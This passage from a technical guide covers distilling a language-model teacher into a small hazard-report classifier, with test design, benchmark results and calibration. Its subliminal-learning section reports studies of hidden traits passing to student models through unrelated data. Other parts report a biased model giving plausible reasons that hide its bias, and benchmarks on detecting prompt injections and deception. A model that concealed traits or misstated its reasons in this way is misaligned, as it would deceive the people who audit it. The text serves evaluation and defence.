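where τ controls how strongly disagreement counts. If the teacher answers every version identically, D is 0 and the weight is 1. With D = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the weight falls to 0.37. On unfamiliar data, this method beat ordinary distillation by an average of 4.3 points at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 14.9 points at answering questions about a text.

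Rewriting messages is worth copying for hazard reports, but the weighting could backfire. A teacher that flags "the plug has gone black" but ignores "the plug is all black now" is inconsistent on a type of message the company must not miss. Staff should label such messages instead of letting the formula give them less weight.

Rewriting a message about a kettle also can't produce a report of a swollen battery. Before a new product goes on sale, the company could have the teacher write reports of the product's likely faults and add them to the training set. The training set will still lack faults that nobody has thought of, so the system also needs a way to pass unfamiliar messages to a larger model or a person.

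### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student can pick up traits from its teacher that have nothing to do with the task. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed themselves:

1. Tell a teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
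2. Discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Students often named cats more than they had before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in Qwen2.5-7B. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the finding from preferences to a numerical skill. The teacher passed it on through lists of ordinary words, but only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities.

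Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A training step that brings the student closer to any of the teacher's outputs can then also move its weights towards the teacher's, including those that produce the preference. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that a shared base model was necessary.

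In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show that a student can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its base model. They trained small models on number lists from teachers with a preference and compared them with control students whose teachers had none. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the typical increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% did, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. With soft labels, preferences also passed between different models, and sharing a base model brought no consistent advantage. Larger models may behave differently, since *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through number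 lists between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues raised a student's rate of naming wolves from 9% to 50%, but the rate fell to 13% when they left out the standard opening instruction used in training. They saw the effect with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues also found it typically absent under full fine-tuning, though Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in one small model. Complicated traits seem harder to pass on. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the belief that "AI is superior to humans" didn't transfer.

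Fixed answers alone don't prevent a student from revealing a hidden trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) passed on animal preferences using only labels that marked one number list as better than another, and detected them through multiple-choice questions. The effects were uneven, and the researchers chose the labels to carry the preference, which an ordinary teacher would not do. Still, a general decision model could reveal such a trait whenever a user asked a relevant question. A hazard student answers only one question, so a hidden trait matters only if it changes the probability of a hazard.

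That could happen if the teacher favoured a particular brand and gave lower hazard probabilities to complaints about it. The bias would be visible in the labels, and staff could find it by comparing errors across brands. It could also affect products missing from the training set. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had a small network memorise random labels from three classes, then trained students on 60% of the examples and tested them on the rest. Students trained on hard labels got about 30% right, no better than guessing. Those trained on the teacher's soft labels got about 50% right, although there was no pattern to learn.

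For a narrow student, subliminal learning is a smaller worry than ordinary errors copied from the teacher. The company can reduce the risk further by keeping irrelevant instructions out of the teacher's prompt and choosing a student from a different model family, if that student is equally accurate.

### The loss of written reasons

A large language model can give a reason for its answer, such as "the customer reports smoke at the plug". The student returns only a score, such as 0.93, so a reviewer has no reasoning to check. Willison ran into this problem when he asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?" Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto lowest. The result might reflect a bias about wealth or race, but he couldn't tell from the scores alone.

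The usual reply is that written reasons are unreliable anyway. Willison concedes that nobody can guarantee a language model's justification is accurate. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) cites research showing that a model's step-by-step reasoning need not reveal how it reached its answer. For example, a model biased toward a brand could dismiss a complaint and give a sensible reason that never mentioned the brand.

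A reason can be useful even if it played no part in the decision, though the reply is right about how models decide. A reviewer given the reason "smoke at the plug" can look for the smoke in the message and check whether the policy counts it as a hazard. If the message mentions only a smoke-grey kettle, the mistake is obvious. The student gives no reason, so the reviewer loses this quick check and has to read the whole message without knowing what to look for.

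The company can recover some of the information by experiment. Because the student is fast and cheap to run, software can delete one phrase at a time and run the message again. If the probability falls from 0.93 to 0.15 without "started smoking at the plug", the student relied on that phrase. If it falls just as far without the brand name, the student relied on the brand name, which should not matter that much. Deletions can leave sentences unlike any in the training set, so small changes in probability mean little. The company could also have the large model explain each flagged message, but its reason for flagging a message may differ from the student's.

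## Testing on rare and difficult cases

In the hazard-report example, a student that never flags anything catches no hazards but still agrees with the teacher on 98.06% of messages, so a test that measures only overall agreement would pass it.

A yes/no question allows only two answers, so when student and teacher agree, they are right or wrong together. Their accuracies can differ only because of the messages on which they disagree:

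student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy = (b − c) / n

Here b is the number of messages on which only the student is right, c is the number on which only the teacher is right, and n is the number of all messages. The never-flagging student disagrees with the teacher on the 19,400 messages that the teacher flags. In 9,900 cases the teacher raised a false alarm, so the student is right. In the other 9,500 the student misses a hazard. It comes out 400 messages ahead in a million, or 0.04 points. Counting hazards and harmless messages separately exposes the problem:

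| Messages | Number | Teacher correct | Never-flagging student correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards | 10,000 | 95% | 0% |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 99% | 100% |

Deußer and colleagues tested whether models could spot void clauses in German consumer contracts, where 4.9% of the 755 clauses were void. With a cut-off of 0.5, Qwen3.8-27B never classified a clause as void, so it was right about 95% of the time but missed every void clause. The researchers scored this task with F1, which combines the share of void clauses found with the share of flagged clauses that are void. Qwen scored 0 and Jev scored a modest 0.204.

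Saving the probabilities as well as the answers also helps. In the same study, Jev missed half of the prompt injections but raised no false alarms. It gave a randomly chosen injection a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless text about 98% of the time. Its probabilities evidently separated the two, and the cut-off caused most of the misses.

The formula lets staff find out which of two models is more accurate by reading only the messages on which the models disagree. But those messages include none of the hazards that both models miss, and a student trained on the teacher's labels will also miss many of the hazards that the teacher misses. To find these shared misses, the company needs test messages that it chose without using either model.

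### Six sets of test messages

| Test set | Example for the hazard student | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of real traffic | 3,000 messages from last month | false-alarm rate and number of flags |
| Known hazards | reports from safety records, returns and injury claims | miss rate |
| Slices | hazards in Spanish, in very long messages, about batteries, from business customers | miss rate for each group |
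| Pairs in which one detail changes the answer | "the plug started smoking" and "the plug started working" | whether the student uses the detail that matters |
| Pairs in which nothing relevant changes | the kettle message in capitals, with typing errors, or about another brand | stability |
| Inputs from outside the task | job applications, spam, empty messages | behaviour where the question makes no sense |

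No single test set can do all of this. The 3,000 random messages contain about 2,970 harmless ones, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.4 percentage points. But they contain only about 30 hazards, so a student that catches all 30 could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%.

A pair should count as correct only when the student gets both messages right. A student that flags every message containing "plug" would get half the messages in the smoking/working pairs right, but would not get any pair fully right.

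Long messages should be tested separately because some models fail on them without warning. In *TypedBench*, both versions of Laya cut off inputs that exceeded their limit and still returned an answer. If a customer complains about the delivery for six paragraphs and mentions smoke in the seventh, the model might confidently answer "no hazard" because the last paragraph was cut off. The company can check for this by moving a hazard sentence from the start of a long message to the end to see whether the answer changes.

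### How many hazards are enough

Suppose the student catches every hazard in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. Catching 60 hazards out of 60 supports a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, which is the teacher's own rate. Supporting a claim that it is below 1% requires catching 300 out of 300.

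Where the company looks for these 300 hazards matters as much as how many it finds. At a base rate of 1%, staff would have to read about 30,000 random messages. Among the messages that the teacher flags, 49% are real hazards, so reading about 610 would be enough. This saves a great deal of work, but the sample excludes every hazard that the teacher missed. A perfect copy of the teacher would catch all 300 and still miss 5% of hazards in use. Even if the test shows a miss rate below 1% on the hazards the teacher catches, the student could be missing all the others, and its overall miss rate could be as high as

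0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

Reading the messages that the teacher didn't flag is a slow way to close this gap. About 500 of those 980,600 messages report hazards, so staff who read 10,000 would find about five. Product returns, injury claims and telephone complaints are better sources, because the company learns of those hazards without any model. But these sources lean towards serious accidents and will under-represent cases like the plug that "gets a bit hot".

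Requiring a perfect score also means that good students will often fail. A student with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching 300 hazards out of 300. If the test allows one miss, it takes about 475 hazards to show a rate below 1%, and with two misses it takes about 630. The company should fix the number of hazards and allowed misses before the test, or it will be tempted to keep adding hazards until the student passes.

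All these figures assume that the cases are independent. If fifty customers describe the same faulty batch of kettles, their reports are closer to one case than to fifty, so the company should count incidents instead of reports. *TypedBench* does something similar for some of its margins of error, resampling the 15 templates behind its 500 support tickets instead of the tickets themselves.

Testing ten slices with 300 hazards each would take 3,000 hazards, which few companies have. With 30 per slice, even a perfect score only rules out miss rates above about 10%. It makes sense to test thoroughly the few slices where failure is likely or would be serious, and to use small samples elsewhere to look for gross failures.

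### Jev and Laya at eleven decision points

Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, ran many of these tests on Jev and Laya. The study covers eleven decisions that the software around a language-model agent makes, such as which tool to call or whether a document contains planted instructions. Li built 7,283 cases from 18 public sources, made 6,640 altered versions, and sent the same text to both models so that their answers could be compared case by case. On the 2,100 cases of one suite, Jev alone was right 455 times and Laya alone 169 times, a lead for Jev of 286 cases, or 13.6 percentage points.

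Jev was significantly more accurate on nine of the eleven decisions, by 10.8 to 46.0 points. The widest gap came from choosing among 60 or more customer intents, where Jev got 81% right and Laya 35%. The error rates on some of the yes/no decisions, with a cut-off of 0.5, say more than the averages:

| Is there …? | Jev misses | Jev false alarms | Laya misses | Laya false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
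| a prompt injection | 7.0% | 7.0% | 22.0% | 21.5% |
| a harmful request | 25.5% | 32.0% | 81.5% | 8.5% |
| a need to call a tool | 2.7% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 74.7% |
| personal data | 15.0% | 66.0% | 77.0% | 39.0% |

Laya had the lower false-alarm rate when detecting harmful requests only because it let most of them through. It did worse than guessing at detecting personal data, because it tended to give texts without personal data a higher probability of containing it than texts that did contain it.

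The personal-data test also shows why paired cases are useful. It used 100 texts containing names, addresses and similar details, and the same 100 texts with those details masked. Jev flagged 85% of the originals but also 66% of the masked versions, a weakness that the first figure alone would not have revealed. Li suspected that placeholders such as "[LASTNAME1]" were triggering the flags and replaced them with ordinary phrases such as "the person", but Jev still flagged 63% of the masked texts.

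The models tied on two decisions. Both were poor at judging whether a passage helps to answer a question, scoring 61.0% and 60.5%. Jev recognised more of the relevant passages, while Laya rejected more of the misleading ones.

The other tie was on model routing, which means deciding whether a cheap language model can handle a request or a strong one is needed. Neither did better than chance. Jev chose the cheap model 99.5% of the time and scored 50.0%, because Li had included equal numbers of each type of request. Li is cautious about this result because most of the requests were multiple-choice questions, which a weak model can get right by luck, so the labels are unreliable.

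Laya detected 71–83% of standalone prompt injections but only 48–51% of those inside a longer document, while Jev detected about 90% of both. The hazard student's test should therefore include reports buried in messages about something else. In a test with 60 possible intents, Laya misclassified all ten Arabic requests and all ten Hindi requests. Ten cases are too few to measure a miss rate, but they were enough to reveal a failure this severe.

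Li also audited the study and found several mistakes, including some in its thresholds and cost estimates. In an early version, Jev got only 31% right on whether a request needed a tool, because the software that assembled the cases had left out the request. With the request restored, Jev got 78.7% right. When building a test set, reading a few dozen inputs exactly as the model receives them can help catch such errors.

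Artificial test cases caused a subtler mistake. Li pasted ordinary search queries into what looked like the output of an email tool, and false alarms rose for every model tested, in one case from 3.3% to 25.0%. When Li used passages that naturally appear in tool output, the effect disappeared for two of the three models and was too small to distinguish from chance for the third. Invented hazard reports could mislead in the same way if they don't read like messages from customers.

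### Options, order and wording

General decision models have some weaknesses that come from taking the question and options as input. When Li increased the number of tools to choose from, Laya's accuracy fell from 100% with two tools to 53.8% with 50 random ones and 31.3% with 50 similar ones. Jev's accuracy also dropped with similar tools, to 84.5% overall, but often more than one tool would have done the job. When only one tool was suitable, Jev was right 98.9% of the time and Laya 61.6%.

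Li attributes the collapse to Laya's limit of 192 tokens for all the options combined, which leaves about four tokens per option when there are 50. *TypedBench* found a similar collapse on a different task, but raising the limit there didn't help, so the cause remains unclear.

The order of the options affects the models' answers, though it shouldn't. When Li reversed the list, 30.3% of Laya's answers and 1.8% of Jev's changed. In routing, the reversal raised Laya's share of "cheap" answers from 58.5% to 82.3%. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that shuffling the options changed 18.6% of the answers from two open language models used in a single pass.

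Reversing the list is a mild test, because it tries only one other order. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tried as many orders as there were options, so that each option appeared once in every position. They compared average accuracy with the share of questions that a model got right in every order:

| Model and number of options | Average accuracy | Correct in every order |
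| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev, 151 options | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| OpenAI's Decisions API, 151 options | 85.6% | 37.8% |
| Mammoth, an open 27-billion-parameter model, 151 options | 95.6% | 93.0% |

With only four options from the same set, Jev lost 0.5 points and OpenAI's model lost 2.1. Requiring 151 correct answers in a row is a strict standard, but a company whose software varies the order of options will encounter some of these errors.

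Two methods have removed models' sensitivity to the order of the options. The method in *Consider, Then Choose* narrows the list and then compares only the leading options. It never uses the original order, and shuffling the options changed none of its answers. Liu and colleagues favour having the network process each option as a separate branch that can use the message but not the other options. When they applied this to their own model without retraining, the sensitivity to order disappeared and average accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

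Wording has a larger effect. Li tried four wordings of the instructions on two samples of cases, and accuracy on each decision varied by 5 to 15 points for both models. An earlier version of the study estimated this effect at only about two points, based on a single paraphrase. Comparisons between the models were more stable. Jev was more accurate on four decisions in all eight combinations of wording and sample, but the more accurate model sometimes changed on routing and passage relevance.

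In *TypedBench*, rewording a rule for assigning priority to support tickets changed Jev's accuracy by up to 24 points. Replacing a question about phishing with its opposite, "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?", lowered Jev's accuracy by 23 points. Both versions of Laya answered a negated question about a customer's anger largely as if the "not" weren't there.

A narrow student with two fixed outputs avoids these problems because its input doesn't include the question or the options. The same study trained a small encoder for each task, and these encoders answered every test item correctly however the question was worded, since they received only the ticket or email. The score was perfect largely because the same templates generated the training and test items. For a real hazard student, the variation that matters is in the customers' wording, so the company should have people rewrite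 known hazard reports in several ways.

These tests should also cover typing style, since people do write in capitals when reporting emergencies such as a kettle fire. Both versions of Laya lost a large share of their ticket-routing accuracy when tickets were converted to capitals, but Jev and the larger open models were barely affected.

Strong models can do badly on inputs from outside the task. When the correct option was missing from the list, Jev chose "none of the above" only about half the time. When the list had neither the correct option nor "none of the above", Jev was nearly as confident as on ordinary items. The hazard student has no "none of the above" option, so the company can't assume that a job application or a supplier's invoice will produce a probability near 0.5.

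### Who decides which answer is right

Having staff label thousands of test messages is expensive. A large language model could do it instead, but its labels may often differ from the existing ones on difficult cases. Li had one check the labels of 360 cases without seeing the existing labels or the answers of two models, Jev and Laya. It agreed with the dataset on 90.0% of the cases that both models had got right, 75.7% of those where they differed, and 12.7% of those that both had got wrong.

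Either the dataset's labels are often wrong in that last group, or the judge makes the same mistakes as the models it is checking. Ambiguous criteria are also part of the explanation. When Li told the judge to read the criteria leniently instead of strictly, it changed its answer on 32 of 114 cases in that group, mostly because "relevant" can mean anything from "on the same subject" to "contains the answer".

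The judge agreed with Jev in 131 of the 145 cases where Jev and Laya disagreed and the judge reached a decision. Li is right not to count this as independent confirmation of Jev's lead, because the judge and Jev may have the same preferences.

A study with human labels suggests that such shared errors are common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgements about chemistry answers, learners' essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On the errors Jev made with the most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

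On criteria with graded levels, the models agreed with one another more than with people. For the essays, agreement on a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.38 between models, 0.18 between models and the human labels, and 0.50 between human raters. Some of the gap between the models' agreement with one another and with the labels may come from noisy labels, or from conventions that the raters followed but nobody wrote down for the models. Still, agreement among three models is much weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

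In the hazard example, if the judge makes the same errors as the teacher, a perfect copy of the teacher will appear to have a miss rate of zero, because the 500 missed hazards will count as correct answers. Staff can still use a language model to find doubtful messages, but they should also label a random sample of the messages on which all the models agree, because any errors the models share will be among them.

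Model judges also affect a benchmark when they are used to select its questions. For OpenDecisions, Geuter and colleagues kept a model-written question only if at least two of three models agreed with the model that wrote it, and dropped both questions in a pair if either failed. Like the filter for their training data, this probably removes some good questions that are hard for models, which are the most important ones for testing difficult cases.

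### Keeping the test secret and fresh

Models may have trained on public test questions, but newly generated questions can also overlap with training data. *TypedBench* generated its phishing emails with a program, using one random seed for the training data and another for 500 test emails. Before duplicates were removed, 273 of the test emails appeared word for word among the 6,000 training emails, and 493 matched if differences in digits were ignored. A search for duplicates should therefore mask numbers, names and order references.

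A test set also becomes less reliable as the company reuses it to compare models. Suppose the company trains twenty versions of the student, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests them all on the same 300 hazards. If their errors are independent, there is a 50% chance that at least one version misses eight or fewer, an apparent miss rate of 2.7% or less. Real versions make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but the version with the best score will still look better than it is.

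As with the teacher's prompts, the final check needs a second set of messages, preferably kept by someone who isn't training the student. Once the team has studied the student's mistakes on that set and added similar messages to the training data, the set can no longer measure how the student handles new cases, and the company needs a new set.

Public benchmarks can be split in the same way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes 112 of its 544 questions public and keeps the rest hidden. Models rank in almost the same order on the public questions as on the full set, so developers can see what the questions are like without being able to train on most of them.

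### Right once and right every time

The 544 questions are simple for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues at Google asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the number of correct answers, they estimated the chance that a model would answer every question in a family correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 83% on it by the usual measure, but the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, are all correct is 5/15, or 33%.

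| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

A lead of 6.6 points on single tries grows to 29.4 points when every answer has to be right. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants. Among the twelve best models, most families with any errors had them on just one of the four questions.

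Models probably fail less often at everyday tasks than these numbers suggest, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual mistakes account for 73% of the wrong answers and matter little for a student model that reads text. A single person working without tools was right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, but nobody tested whether people are consistent across the variants.

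Gemini 3.6 Flash got 44.7% of the families entirely right at its highest reasoning setting, but only 8.0% with reasoning switched off, when it works more like a single-pass model. Nobody had trained it to decide without reasoning, so a distilled student may lose much less. Testing the student on variants would show whether it does.

The company learns little about a student by repeating the same message, because single-pass models almost always give the same answer again. When Li ran 420 cases a second time, Laya changed none of its answers and Jev changed one. Testing variants of a message is more informative because it can show whether a student's misses are random or concentrated on certain reports. If a student catches 95% of hazard reports and its misses are random, it will catch all four versions of a report 81% of the time and almost never miss all four. If its misses are concentrated,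 it may catch every version of most reports but miss every version of "the plug has gone black".

Both students have a miss rate of 5%, but the one with concentrated misses is more dangerous. When several customers report the same fault, a student with scattered misses will probably flag at least one report, and staff can then investigate. A student that always misses blackened plugs will flag none of those reports, however many arrive. The company should therefore group its test hazards by type of fault and look first for types the student never caught. The overall miss rate still matters because some faults are reported by only one customer, which gives the student a single chance to catch them.

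## Calibrating probabilities and setting thresholds

The hazard student returns a probability, and the company has to decide how high it must be before the software flags a message. Most of the error rates in the tests above were measured at a threshold of 0.5, which makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. If the probabilities are accurate, the company can calculate a better threshold with one line of arithmetic.

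### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability. In each bin it takes the gap between the average stated probability and how often the event happened, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the messages:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |frequency in bin b − average probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of messages in bin b and N is the total. For a made-up test set of 1,000 messages with extra hazards:

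| Average stated probability | Messages | Real hazards | Gap | Weighted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 800 | 16 (2%) | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| 0.40 | 120 | 36 (30%) | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 60 (75%) | 0.15 | 0.012 |
| Total | 1,000 | 112 | | ECE = 0.048 |

Published calibration figures for decision models usually cover only the probability of the chosen answer, a limitation that *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) criticises. On a yes/no question, ECE calculated this way can miss a consistent bias. Suppose a student gives half the messages a hazard probability of 0.9 when the true rate is 0.8, and the other half 0.1 when the true rate is zero. It overstates the hazard probability by 0.1 in both halves. But it has 90% confidence in every answer it chooses, and 90% of those answers are right, so its ECE is zero. The company should calculate ECE on the hazard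 probability itself, as in the table.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a hazard and 0 otherwise:

| Message | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kettle smoking at the plug | 0.93 | 1 | 0.0049 |
| "The plug has gone black" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.8100 |
| Smoke-grey kettle | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Late delivery | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
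| Average | | | 0.226 |

A lower Brier score is better, and one confident mistake accounts for most of the total. Some papers add up the squared differences for every option, which doubles the score on a yes/no question.

A student can do well on both measures and still be useless. Here are three ways of scoring the million monthly messages:

| Output | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 for every message | 0 | 0.0099 |
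| The teacher's answers, as 1 or 0 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| The teacher's answers, as 0.49 or 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0053 |

The first row is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of messages do report a hazard, and it scores better than the teacher's raw answers on both measures. But it gives a message about a smoking kettle the same probability as one about a late parcel. The third row replaces the teacher's "yes" and "no" with the actual share of hazards in each group, which halves the Brier score without changing the ranking of the messages.

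Kev's smallest version, with 0.8 billion parameters, comes close to the first row. Duan and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.3% for it on JEVal, better than Jev's 5.3%, though it answered only half the questions correctly. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested the same model on whether a Stack Overflow document was relevant to a query. It ranked a relevant document above an irrelevant one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning raised this to 81% but worsened the ECE from 5.1% to 16.0%. The fine-tuned model is still the better starting point, because poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking.

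### Temperature and Platt scaling

Both common repairs work on the student's score z, the logarithm of the odds of a hazard. A probability of 0.90 corresponds to a score of about 2.2, 0.50 to 0, and 0.01 to −4.6. Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found to be surprisingly effective for its simplicity, takes three steps:

1. Set aside labelled messages that played no part in training, with hazards at their natural rate.
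2. Divide every score by the same number T and convert the results back to probabilities.
3. Try different values of T and keep the one that makes the correct labels most probable.

As with the answer readout, a T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, which helps an overconfident student. But it can't help a student that overstates hazards across the board, for example because half its training set was hazards. Platt scaling can, because it fits a slope a and a shift b:

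corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

| Student's output | Temperature, T = 2 | Platt, a = 0.8 and b = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. The correction for a training set that is half hazards divides the odds by 99, which is the case where a = 1 and b = −4.6.

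Neither method changes the order of the messages. If the student scores "the plug has gone black" below a message about a smoke-grey kettle, any correction with a positive slope will keep it below. Li applied Platt scaling to Laya's judgements of whether a passage helps to answer a question, fitting it on half the cases. On the other half, the ECE fell from 22% to 2.7%. Laya still ranked a helpful passage above an unhelpful one only about 61% of the time, so its corrected probabilities are well calibrated but do a poor job of separating helpful passages from unhelpful ones.

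It is also hard to set a threshold when scores take few distinct values. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing or spam, and it returned only 11 different values across the whole collection. A threshold chosen on one set of emails to give a 1% false-alarm rate gave 4% on another. Temperature scaling made no difference, because the threshold still fell between the same two values. This problem is more likely when a language model writes its probability as text, because a student model normally outputs a continuous score, whether it learned from hard labels or averaged votes.

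### Deriving the threshold from costs

If a message has a hazard probability p, flagging it wastes C_FA, the cost of a false alarm, with probability 1 − p. Leaving it unflagged costs C_miss with probability p. Flagging is cheaper on average when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_FA

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Allahyar and colleagues give the same rule for GLiDE. If a missed hazard and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed hazard is 200 times as bad, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.005. The company would then flag a message with only a 0.02 probability of a hazard, and among messages right at the threshold, staff would read about 200 to find one hazard.

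Nobody knows exactly how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm, so it helps to work backwards from the threshold to the ratio it implies. If staff have time to read only the messages scored above 0.05, the company is in effect treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Managers who think that ratio is too low should hire more readers or find a student model that ranks messages better.

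When there are more than two actions, the same rule selects the one with the lowest expected cost. Taking the most probable option instead can lead to poor decisions even when the probabilities are good. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), Jev had the best Brier score of five models on two medical benchmarks, but ranked fourth on one of them at choosing the right action, and rarely chose to ask for more information.

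### Probabilities near zero

With a threshold of 0.005, the quality of decisions depends almost entirely on whether the student can distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.01. Overall ECE barely reflects this difference, since with ten equal-width bins both values fall in the lowest bin.

Suppose the student gives 100,000 of the million messages a probability of 0.001, but 1,000 of them report hazards, so the probability should be 0.01. This error adds at most 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.0009 to the ECE, but because of it the company leaves all 100,000 messages unflagged and misses a tenth of its hazards. Flagging them would have caused 99,000 false alarms, which is about half as bad as 1,000 misses when each miss counts as 200 false alarms.

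Staff can check the probabilities near the threshold by reading messages from that region. Among 2,000 randomly chosen messages with a predicted probability of 0.001, there should be about two hazards. If there are twenty, the probabilities are about ten times too low. Staff would learn much less about messages near the threshold by reading 2,000 drawn from all traffic.

### How accurate current models' probabilities are

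The best overall figures are good. On the calibration sample of the Hugging Face Decision Index, GLiDE's main 27-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 2.0%, the lowest of the ten highest-ranked models. Its average confidence was 82.6% and its accuracy 81.5%. Allahyar and colleagues fitted no temperature or other correction afterwards, so the calibration came from training. They also report what happens when an application accepts only answers above a given confidence:

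| Minimum confidence | Answers kept | Accuracy of those kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 100% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 97.4% |

The confidence clearly separates easy cases from hard ones, since the 44% of answers with confidence below 0.9 were right only about 61% of the time. But calibration varied by subject, with an ECE of 1.8% on language tasks, 3.9% on tool use and 7.5% on knowledge questions. It was also worse for most of the smaller GLiDE models. Those with 2 billion and 0.8 billion parameters, which are closer in size to a hazard student, had ECEs of 6.6% and 7.6%.

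A calibration score pooled over many tasks can hide larger errors on individual tasks. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used Jev to detect ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models, such as deception and leaking private data. Jev's ECE was 4.7% when they pooled all the benchmarks, but 16.8% within a typical benchmark, though even a perfectly calibrated model would have scored 7.4% there because the samples were small. Jev's probabilities were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors partly cancelled out in the pooled score. Messoudi and Mansar also found that ECE varied widely between tasks, from 3.4% on one set of harmful prompts to 29% on judging the relevance of scientific papers.

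The same threshold therefore has different consequences for different models and tasks. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that, at a threshold of 0.9, the answers accepted from Microsoft-Decision-1 contained more errors than those from Clef, another decision model. Laya is much worse, with errors in 26% of the answers it gave Li at a confidence of 0.9 or more.

Li also found that the "confidence" field in Laya's output measures how spread out the probabilities are, and that it differs from the top probability by 0.30 on average. A team that chose its threshold using one number and applied it to the other would make wrong decisions without seeing an error message. Jev's confidence formula for choices can cause the same mistake.

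Tests on real data show how often a group of predictions came true, but not the correct probability for a single case. Duan and colleagues therefore used problems whose exact probabilities can be calculated from the numbers in the question. In 100 of them, Jev had to judge which of four labels a hidden item had, given only how common each label was. It picked the most likely label every time. On average, that label had a true probability of 35.6%, but Jev gave it 89.4%. In another 100 problems, a clue changed the odds. Jev picked the most likely label 67 times, and its probability for that label was off by 28 percentage points on average.

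The language model Qwen3.8-27B did better on the first set even without reasoning. It picked the likeliest label 98 times and was off by 2.9 points. With reasoning, it was right every time on both sets and off by less than a point. A plausible explanation for Jev's error is that its probabilities measure confidence that an option is the best choice, rather than the chance that the option is true. The two are usually the same when the text contains the answer, as the kettle message does. They differ when the outcome is uncertain even to someone who has read everything, as when the company asks whether a reported fault will cause an injury. Cost-based thresholds are unsafe for such questions until the company has compared the probabilities with actual outcomes.

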